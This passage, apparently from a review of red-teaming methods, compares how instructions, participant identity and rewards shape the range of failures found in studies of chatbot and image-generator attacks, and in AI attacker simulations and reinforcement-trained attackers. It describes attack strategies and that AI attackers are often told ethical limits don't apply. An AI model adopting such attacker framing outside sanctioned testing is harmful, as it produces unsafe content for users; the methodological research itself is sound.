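Some organisers have changed red-teamers' instructions or recruited different people. These exercises come closer than laboratory studies to showing what broadens the search for AI failures, because participants attacked real AI systems. But the organisers usually changed several things at once, and few counted failure types before and after.

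### A new instruction for every attempt

Google DeepMind's STAR study is the fullest trial of parameterised instructions with human red-teamers. In January 2024, 225 people living in the United States held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Before each conversation, software filled in a template with up to five slots:

- a rule from the company's safety policy for the red-teamer to make the chatbot break
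- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- a situation to act out, such as searching for information or looking for entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting
- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

In one sample instruction, the red-teamer has to make the chatbot break a rule against promoting or enabling access to harmful goods, services and activities. They have to be highly adversarial, pretend to be using the chatbot to learn about something, and then choose a topic on which they think it might break the rule. The fifth slot, for a demographic group, is missing because this rule doesn't concern one.

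Suppose the bank wrote a similar template with twelve rules, one for each of its chatbot's failure types, and filled the rule slot at random. About a twelfth of the assignments would be for insults, however much the red-teamers liked provoking them. The chance that nobody would get the rule about unapproved loans in 100 attempts is (11/12)^100, or about 1 in 6,000. But someone at the bank would have to think of that rule first. Red-teamers could also repeat themselves within a rule, since they would still choose the topic and the wording.

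Random assignment also makes the results easier to analyse. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between races or between genders in how often the chatbot produced hate speech or stereotypes, but it was more likely to produce them about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-white women. A team that chose its own targets might never have made enough attempts on each combination to notice this.

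The template also has drawbacks. Weidinger and colleagues limited it to five slots because people can keep only so many requirements in mind, and they warn that such specific instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise. They suggest that specialists could treat the instructions as a starting point. That would give them more freedom but also let them return to their favourite attacks.

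### What the map and the table show

STAR's claim of better coverage rests largely on a map of conversations, in which software placed similar ones close together. Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 collection and the 2023 DEF CON contest, along with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable, and looked at how each set was spread across the map. In the main text they report "low clustering" for STAR compared with the other exercises, but in the map's caption they report similar coverage and clustering.

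The paper also divides the map into 20 clusters and lists how many conversations from each source fall into each one. From those counts we can calculate the two measures of breadth introduced earlier, neither of which the researchers report:

| Theme of the cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
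| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Mathematics | 0.2% | 9.2% | <0.1% | 2.2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| **Share of the three largest clusters** | 52% | 43% | 56% | 55% |
| **Effective number of clusters (of 20)** | 10.7 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

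STAR had the most concentrated conversations of the three exercises by both measures, but the exercises had different scopes, so this doesn't mean that the template failed. STAR focused on hate speech and stereotypes, and about half of its conversations fall into the two bias clusters in the table or a third cluster about demographic hate. Those three clusters hold 15 percent of Anthropic's conversations and 7 percent of DEF CON's.

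The table is good evidence that red-teamers test the areas they are assigned. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that red-teamers in the other two exercises drifted into areas that were not the main targets, such as the release of personal data. At DEF CON, though, the assigned tasks included getting the model to release personal data. The personal data and mathematics clusters make up about the same shares of the sample as the credit card and mathematical-error tasks did of the whole contest.

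If instructions steer people this strongly, an organiser might get more varied conversations by running several exercises with different instructions than by looking for one ideal set. Pooling the three exercises raises the effective number of clusters to 16.5. The larger sample can't explain much of that increase, because the effective number changes little once there are thousands of conversations. But the exercises also used different chatbots in different years, and the software may have grouped the conversations partly by the style of the chatbots' replies.

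Requests for advice and recommendations were the largest source of user complaints, at 30 percent of the flagged conversations, but made up less than 1 percent of the three exercises' pooled red-teaming. Part of the gap arose because STAR's participants couldn't upload documents as ordinary users could. Still, a bank that reads its customers' complaints before writing its template might find rules that nobody on the red team would have proposed.

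These figures all describe the topics of the conversations, whether or not the attack succeeded, so they don't show how many failure types each exercise found. They also can't show what the template added, because no group attacked the same chatbot with an open brief. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of varying the method experimentally.

### Attackers from the targeted group

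STAR included a planned comparison of red-teamers. When the template named a demographic group, members of that group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders carried out the other half. Weidinger and colleagues expected members to know the stereotypes about their own group better and so write more realistic attacks.

Members and outsiders had similar success. Members made the chatbot break the assigned rule in 26 percent of attacks and outsiders in 29 percent (p = 0.30). Members made it break at least one rule, assigned or not, in 41 percent of attacks and outsiders in 35 percent (p = 0.10). The gap between the two rates was 15 points for members and 6 for outsiders, so members may have come across more failures that they hadn't been asked to find, but the researchers didn't test that difference. Annotators rated only the assigned rule, so the attackers themselves probably reported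 the other broken rules, and members may just have been more inclined to report them.

Identity had a clearer effect on annotation. Annotators who belonged to the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases, versus 39 percent for outsiders (p = 0.01). (The paper's text gives 30 percent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39.) The gap was significant for hate speech (50 versus 41 percent) but not for stereotypes (44 versus 41 percent).

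The two groups of annotators also seemed to notice different things. In the cases the researchers read closely, members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as praise for a talent the whole group supposedly shares, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. If the bank's annotators all came from one group, its records might therefore lack a kind of failure that its red-teamers had provoked.

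STAR's success rates can't show whether members and outsiders find different failures. Researchers could check by sorting each group's successful attacks by stereotype and comparing the two lists.

### People who attack a stereotype about themselves

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied participatory red-teaming, in which people affected by a harm do the testing. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice.

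Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. They drew on their own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around such a parent. Another participant argued that someone who had not experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". That may be true, but it can't be tested with this study's data because everyone who took part had experienced it.

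Once an attack had worked, the participants also tended to keep its structure and change the characters or the setting. One person used the same strategy in five of eight attacks, changing only the role the chatbot had to play. Anthropic's crowdworkers had similarly reused their template for insults, but they earned more by working faster. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same $38, so payment by volume can't explain the repetition here. Fixation could explain it, but so could a sensible decision to keep using a method that worked, since participants had 45 minutes and one assigned target.

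To limit copying, the organisers illustrated their templates for six general strategies with unrelated subjects, so that participants would have to supply their own content. Most participants kept the templates open while they worked. They said examples about their own stereotype, or other participants' successful attacks, would have helped more. They may be as mistaken about examples as the engineering professors were, so the suggestion is worth testing before an organiser adopts it.

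Repeating a method did not confine participants to one kind of result. Kim and colleagues identified seven kinds of harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, including adding prejudices the user hadn't mentioned and presenting discrimination as a fact of life. From their counts, we calculate that the effective number of kinds was 6.3 out of 7. However, some spread was inevitable because the researchers derived the kinds from the same replies. All seven are also ways of expressing a single prejudice.

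Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, they felt worse about how others saw their group, and five of the 20 had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Many also felt proud of protecting others like them. Organisers who ask people to attack a stereotype about themselves risk causing this distress, and nobody has measured how much the exercise broadens the range of failures found.

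### A different brief for each round

In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues changed the instructions as their project went on. Over four rounds, twenty trained annotators wrote roughly 41,000 short texts to try to fool a hate speech detector, including some that were hateful and some that only looked hateful.

In the first round, annotators relied on their own creativity and the program's instant feedback. In the second, the researchers gave them a list of "pivots", kinds of content that earlier research had found difficult for such programs. In the third, annotators took inspiration from real hate sites, and in the fourth, each also had a target group to focus on.

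The researchers recorded the type of hate from the second round onwards:

| Type of hate | Round 2: list of pivots | Round 3: real-world inspiration | Round 4: assigned target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attacks and insults | 71% | 64% | 62% |
| Subtle or implied abuse | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| Describing people as less than human | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Threats | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Support for hateful groups or acts | 1% | 2% | 1% |
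| **Effective number of types (of 5)** | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| **All texts that fooled the program** | 34% | 28% | 28% |

The effective numbers, which we can calculate from the paper's counts, hardly changed. Annotators wrote more subtle abuse in the later rounds but fewer threats, so the mix changed but was not much more varied.

The new instructions may have caused that shift, since people who read real hate sites may see more implied abuse than they would have invented. But annotators also had a practical reason to make the change, because over the three rounds subtle abuse fooled the program 46 percent of the time and threats only 18 percent. Annotators could see from the feedback which texts worked, and they said in discussions that they had adjusted their writing to it.

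Between rounds, the researchers also retrained the program on each round's texts, updated the guidelines and gave the annotators more practice. From the second round, about half of the texts were edited versions of others, meant to turn a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse. These were written without live feedback. The share of texts that fooled the program fell from 55 percent in the first round to 28 percent in the last, but this was mainly because the program improved, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the instructions.

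The project also can't show whether any of the instructions broadened the search compared with letting annotators write freely, because nobody recorded the types of hate in the first round. The paper doesn't report the targets of hate for each round either, and the fourth round's assignments should have affected those most. The published dataset labels each annotator anonymously, so researchers could still study how individuals' habits developed.

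In the second round, some annotators wrote a standard sentence and changed only the group it attacked. They did this to cover many groups and to exploit a weakness in the program as often as possible. The list of suggested targets had 29 groups, and an annotator could have used one sentence for all of them. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates.

### A contest that rewarded variety

Organizers can also change the instructions by telling people that variety counts. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of requests and images.

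Contestants earned points when trained raters agreed that a request looked safe and its image was unsafe. A "creativity score" then multiplied their points. Using a wide range of failure types, using a wide range of attacks and targeting many different groups each added 0.05 to the multiplier. Submitting few near-duplicates, which the organisers identified by comparing the spelling of requests, added 0.5. Contestants could therefore earn the largest reward for variety by changing their wording, even if they kept provoking the same type of failure.

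Submissions were still concentrated in a few failure types. By the contestants' own labels, 55 percent contained sexually explicit images, 27 percent stereotypes, 21 percent violence and 2 percent hate symbols or harassment (a submission could have several labels). One contestant tried about 7,000 requests and contributed 37 percent of all submissions. Because every contestant had the same scoring system, the results don't show whether submissions would have been even more concentrated without it.

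The raters may have made the imbalance worse. Contestants labelled 407 images as stereotypes, but a majority of the five raters applied that label to only three images in the whole collection. For sexually explicit images, the figures were 821 and 769. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they consider a stereotype. A contestant who noticed how the raters judged would have had good reason to submit nudity instead. A developer who kept only what most raters confirmed would have discarded nearly every stereotype.

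No one in Africa had submitted a request in the first round, so the organisers took the second round to Sub-Saharan Africa. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that 83 of the second round's 111 participants came from 14 countries in the region. The organisers added challenges on set themes such as stereotypes and requests in participants' own languages. They also held events and online sessions, and offered rewards for milestones.

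In the second round, participants found new failures that depended on local knowledge. Some considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe because people where they lived associated cats with witchcraft. Only about 3 percent of requests used an African language, although one of the themes encouraged it. The organisers changed the people, the themes and the rewards together, so any of these changes could have led to the new failures.

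### The same form with different people

In a later project, *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. More than 500 people, mostly students, submitted 26,139 pairs of requests and images. The researchers compared these with 3,025 pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, whose participants came mainly from North America. The project reused the contest's form for submitting images, which makes the comparison somewhat cleaner.

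The new submissions were spread more evenly across harm types, attacks and targeted groups. Only 83 requests appeared in both collections. Religion came up more in India, and race and ethnicity more in Ghana and Nigeria. The pattern resembles the imaginary team whose members have different favourites.

Adversarial Nibbler produced a large group of requests unlike anything in the new collection, but most of them came from one contestant. One person with unusual habits can therefore make a collection look broader, and organisers can't count on finding another such person for the next contest.

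Some of the failures would have been hard for outsiders to recognise. A participant in India asked for a picture of children greeting their elders respectfully and got a child shaking hands, but the local custom is for children to touch their elders' feet. An American who typed the same request might have seen nothing wrong with the picture. Participants decided for themselves what to submit, so they reported only the failures they recognised. In this kind of exercise, participants' identities can affect which failures they find by affecting how they judge what they see.

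The evidence that identity made the difference is incomplete. Both groups had the same form and instructions for submitting images, but only the new participants attended workshops, where organisers encouraged them to use local metaphors and symbols. Their supervisors gave them daily guidance. Each month, the researchers gave the supervisors original submissions as examples to follow and repetitive ones as examples to avoid. This may have discouraged repetition or led people to imitate the original submissions, but there was no comparison group that worked without the examples.

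The universities also paid participants differently. Those in India paid fixed amounts with weekly quotas, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid for each request. Pay alone probably doesn't explain why hate and harassment were more common in Nigeria, because participants in Ghana were paid the same way and their submissions were broadly similar to those from India.

If the bank serves customers in Polish, it should recruit Polish speakers both to attack the chatbot and to judge its answers, even without knowing exactly what caused the difference. These exercises don't show whether Polish speakers would also find more failures in English.

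### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have randomly assigned human red-teamers to see examples or not and then counted the types of failure they found. Feffer and colleagues point out that earlier reviews of red-teaming did not study the instructions. In the exercises they reviewed, the instructions ranged from no examples to complete attacks, but each organiser also chose the participants, the pay and the system under test. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions while keeping the rest constant, but their attackers were AI models.

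A few studies with people come close. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 professionals red-teamed without help, then with software that suggested attacks by category, and then with software that suggested attacks from the viewpoint of invented characters. Because the unaided session came first, any improvement could be due to practice. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 ordinary users searched image generators for bias over three weeks, but the researchers first showed them varied examples from experts. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) used random assignment only to decide which of two systems each of its six participants would test.

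The missing experiment would not have to be large. Suppose people who see no sample report find five failure types each on average, with a standard deviation of two, and the bank wants to know whether a sample reduces the average by one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each half of the experiment needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1² = 63 people

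The experiment would need 126 people, compared with STAR's 225 red-teamers. If each of the 126 worked for 45 minutes, the red-teaming would take about 95 hours, compared with 1,614 hours for STAR.

The bank should treat both halves the same except for the sample report, and keep the annotators who sort the failures from knowing who saw it. It should also draw random teams of ten from each half and combine each team's reports, because a sample report might barely change how many types of failure each person finds but lead everyone to find the same ones. Only the combined reports would show that effect.

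## Simulations with AI models as red-teamers

An AI model can attack a chatbot thousands of times under one set of instructions, then do so again under another with no memory of the first. Researchers can therefore change only the instructions, which organisers of human red-teaming exercises have rarely managed. But people may not respond to those changes as models do.

### How instructions differ

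Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which instructions differ. Some concern the text, such as its length, how narrowly it names a risk, and whether it gives examples or defines harm. Others concern the exercise, such as who takes part, what they earn, and how they report a failure. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Human red-teamers had between 30 minutes and two weeks, and earned from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for an expert's work.

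Organisers also write different instructions for people and for AI models. They usually give people a goal, perhaps some topics to try, and a list of things not to do. They typically give an AI attacker a role to play and often tell it that ethical limits don't apply. Many automated systems send the attacker a score after each attempt, whereas people's attempts are usually judged after the exercise.

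### Forty-five versions of five templates

Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisers had written for people. The instructions came from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each set to target three types of harm (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named one way of causing it.

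GLM-4.7-Flash, a freely available model, wrote 100 attacks for each version, and an automated process refined them. With five target models, that came to 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
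| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects. The main patterns held when a more capable commercial model served as the attacker and when it served as the target. The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target.

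The least effective level of detail depends on the type of harm. As the instructions became more specific, success fell steadily from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 percent for physical harm. Psychological harm was the only category where success recovered at the highest level of detail, falling from 20.7 to 16.0 percent and then rising to 22.7 percent. The bank would therefore need to test different levels of detail on the failures it cares about.

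### Too few templates to isolate the examples

Feffer and colleagues controlled the harm and the level of detail, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on its template:

| | Defines harm | Does not define harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives examples** | UK AISI | Anthropic |
| **Gives no examples** | Meta | KAIST, Gray Swan |

The comparison of examples sets two templates against three others, and the templates also differ in purpose and tone. Twenty thousand attempts don't make up for having only five templates. Feffer and colleagues allowed for differences between templates in their statistical model, but they acknowledge that the effects of examples and definitions may partly reflect other features of the templates.

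The two effects are closely connected in these averages. The UK AISI template includes both examples and definitions, so the gap between the success rates of templates with examples (21.7 percent) and templates with definitions (15.1 percent) must come from the other template in each group, which is Anthropic's for examples and Meta's for definitions. If every template supplied about the same number of attempts, Anthropic's succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than Meta's. That difference alone makes examples look helpful and definitions look harmful, whatever its cause.

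The comparison by instruction length has a similar problem. The original KAIST template has 73 words, the UK AISI one has 373, and the other three have between 138 and 169, so the results for short and long instructions probably depend heavily on one template each. Short instructions also had a lower raw success rate than long ones, but did better after statistical adjustment for other differences.

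"Examples" can mean example topics or complete sample attacks. Anthropic's template lists example topics but contains no complete sample attack, so its success rate is weak evidence of what would happen if the bank handed out a full report of an insult.

### More successes, but perhaps fewer types

The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how varied the successes were. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 attempts with each kind of instruction and gets the experiment's average success rates. Without examples, it records 144 failures, 18 of each of eight types. With an example of an insult, it records 217 failures, of which 200 are insults and 17 are wrong fees. The success rate rises by half, but the number of failure types falls from eight to two.

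Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples help the attacker by giving it a pattern to imitate. If so, the attacker may have succeeded more often with examples because it searched more narrowly, so its higher success rate is compatible with fixation.

Their data could help settle this. They are keeping the attacks and replies private but will share them with researchers on request. In the least detailed versions, the attacker could choose from a whole category of harm, so a researcher could measure variety by counting how many narrower harms the attacker tried with each template. The result would still be tentative, because there are only five templates.

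Feffer and colleagues also say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants, and they hope their work will lead to such studies.

### Attackers with invented identities

Another way to vary an AI attacker's instructions is to change who it pretends to be. In the 2025 version of *PersonaTeaming*, Deng and colleagues added characters to RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model rewrites harmful requests using different combinations of risk and attack style. Two characters were experts (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other tests, the model generated new characters as it went along.

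The 2025 version tested one target model, and the 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* tested six. The variety score below runs from 0 to 1 and rises as attacks have fewer words in common:

| Character | Success, 2025 | Variety, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Variety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
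| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

In both tests, a single expert raised the success rate but made the wording less varied. Variety fell much less for the historical revisionist in the second test, and the yoga instructor moved from below the baseline to above it, so the effect of any one character seems unreliable. Generating new characters at least maintained variety in both tests. This fits the earlier calculation, in which people with different favourites find more together than people with the same ones.

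The score measures wording, though, and neither version counted failure types. Every test also drew on the same collection of harmful requests, so a harm missing from that collection could easily be missing from the attacks too, whichever character the model adopted. A second measure in the 2025 version compared how successful attacks changed the meaning of the original requests. By this measure, attacks by the two experts were as varied as those with no character (1.66 and 1.65), so even the apparent narrowing depends on the measure used.

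The characters don't show what real people would do. Deng and colleagues say that their method is not designed to reproduce the strategies of red-teamers with those backgrounds, and that the characters can be stereotypical. If an AI model's attacks are more inventive when it plays a yoga instructor, that isn't evidence that a bank should hire yoga instructors as red-teamers.

### Attackers that narrow as they learn

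The attackers in those experiments followed instructions without further training. Developers can also train an attacker by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) did this in three separate runs. For each training update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Training then made successful attacks more likely, and only success earned a reward.

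After 24 updates, attacks on the same request were 37 to 39 percent closer together in meaning than at the start. The attacks had also become longer, which affects the similarity measure, but attacks of similar length were still about 30 percent closer together. In two of the three runs, attacks became more varied before they narrowed. The attacker's first attempt succeeded for at most 4 percent of the test requests before training and for between 58 and 85 percent by the end.

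*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes another run in which more than 80 percent of the attacks eventually began with the same four words, yet the overlap in three-word sequences across whole attacks hardly changed. An organiser who checks only for repeated phrases might therefore mistake a narrow search for a broad one.

The second study also tested whether the attacker narrowed because Tava kept retraining the target to refuse attacks that worked, which might have left the attacker with fewer options. An attacker facing an unchanging target narrowed sooner, losing about half of its variety after 12 updates, compared with 11 percent for one whose target was retrained. After 24 updates, both had lost nearly half. Smaller training steps delayed the narrowing and reduced the loss to about 30 percent, but did not prevent it.

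Tava concludes that the narrowing probably came from rewarding only success when some attacks had a lasting advantage. New attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. This resembles the explanation that people repeat a known failure because they are rewarded for it. But Tava did not test the conclusion by changing the reward, and ran each condition only once. The advantage could also come from biases in the model that judged the attacks.

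A simple calculation shows why even a small advantage could matter. Suppose an attacker divides its attempts equally between two strategies, one that succeeds 60 percent of the time and one that succeeds 50 percent of the time. In each new round, it divides its attempts in proportion to the previous round's successes. The better strategy's share after *n* rounds is

0.6^n / (0.6^n + 0.5^n)

That is 90 percent after 12 rounds and 99 percent after 24. In the first 12 rounds, the attacker loses most of its variety, while the overall success rate rises only from 55 to 59 percent.

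Tava's attacker read no sample attacks and had no human memory or habits. A system that rewards success can therefore produce a narrow set of reports, so that pattern alone doesn't show that people have a memory block or have copied an example. The result doesn't rule out habit as a cause in people, because training strengthens whatever worked before, much as practice can create a mental set. Rewards for success also can't explain every narrow search by people, since Anthropic's crowdworkers had no such reward.

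### From AI attackers to people

Language models can behave as though they were fixated. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models asked for ideas kept returning to familiar solutions, and that surprising keywords or encouragement to "think outside the box" only partly helped. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this could happen. A model generates each piece of text from what comes before it, so if it is listing ideas for fitness products and the first one tracks progress, later ones may too. Feffer and colleagues asked their attacker for lists of 20 attacks, so the first attack on each list could have influenced the other 19.

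But a remedy that works on a model may not work on people. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) discusses a prompt that asks for short ideas first and then for bolder, more distinct versions of them. The prompt substantially increased the variety of models' ideas but had essentially no effect on people's. The paper concludes that telling people to diversify is largely ineffective once they have settled on a line of thinking. That may hold for general requests, but people have responded to more specific ones, such as the linguists' paid challenges to data writers. If the bank tested "be more varied" on an AI attacker, it might adopt an instruction that doesn't help its staff.

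AI attackers also refuse some requests. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off their attacker's step-by-step reasoning because the model refused to write attacks with it on. They suggest that definitions of harm may have lowered success by triggering refusals. A person who has agreed to red-team a chatbot is unlikely to quit after reading a definition, and may find it useful.

Human red-teamers have inhibitions too. The 11 professionals in the 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* wrote characters for the software to use, and were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when they wrote in the first person. One said that writing "I" "felt too close and I kept pulling back". Some gaps in a human team's reports may therefore reflect discomfort, which a simulation wouldn't reveal. Several also said that the software's suggestions helped them stop repeating the same patterns. That is a more direct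 reason to use AI with human red-teamers than any similarity between them, though people can misjudge what helps them.

Results that depend on the target are the most likely to apply to people. Attacks on GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, succeeded about 5 percent of the time when instructions named physical harms more specifically and 14 percent when they named only the general category. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to the target's safeguards, which people would face too. The effect of instruction length depends more on the attacker. A model can process several hundred words of instructions at once, but people may lose track of some of them, which is why STAR has a limit of five slots.
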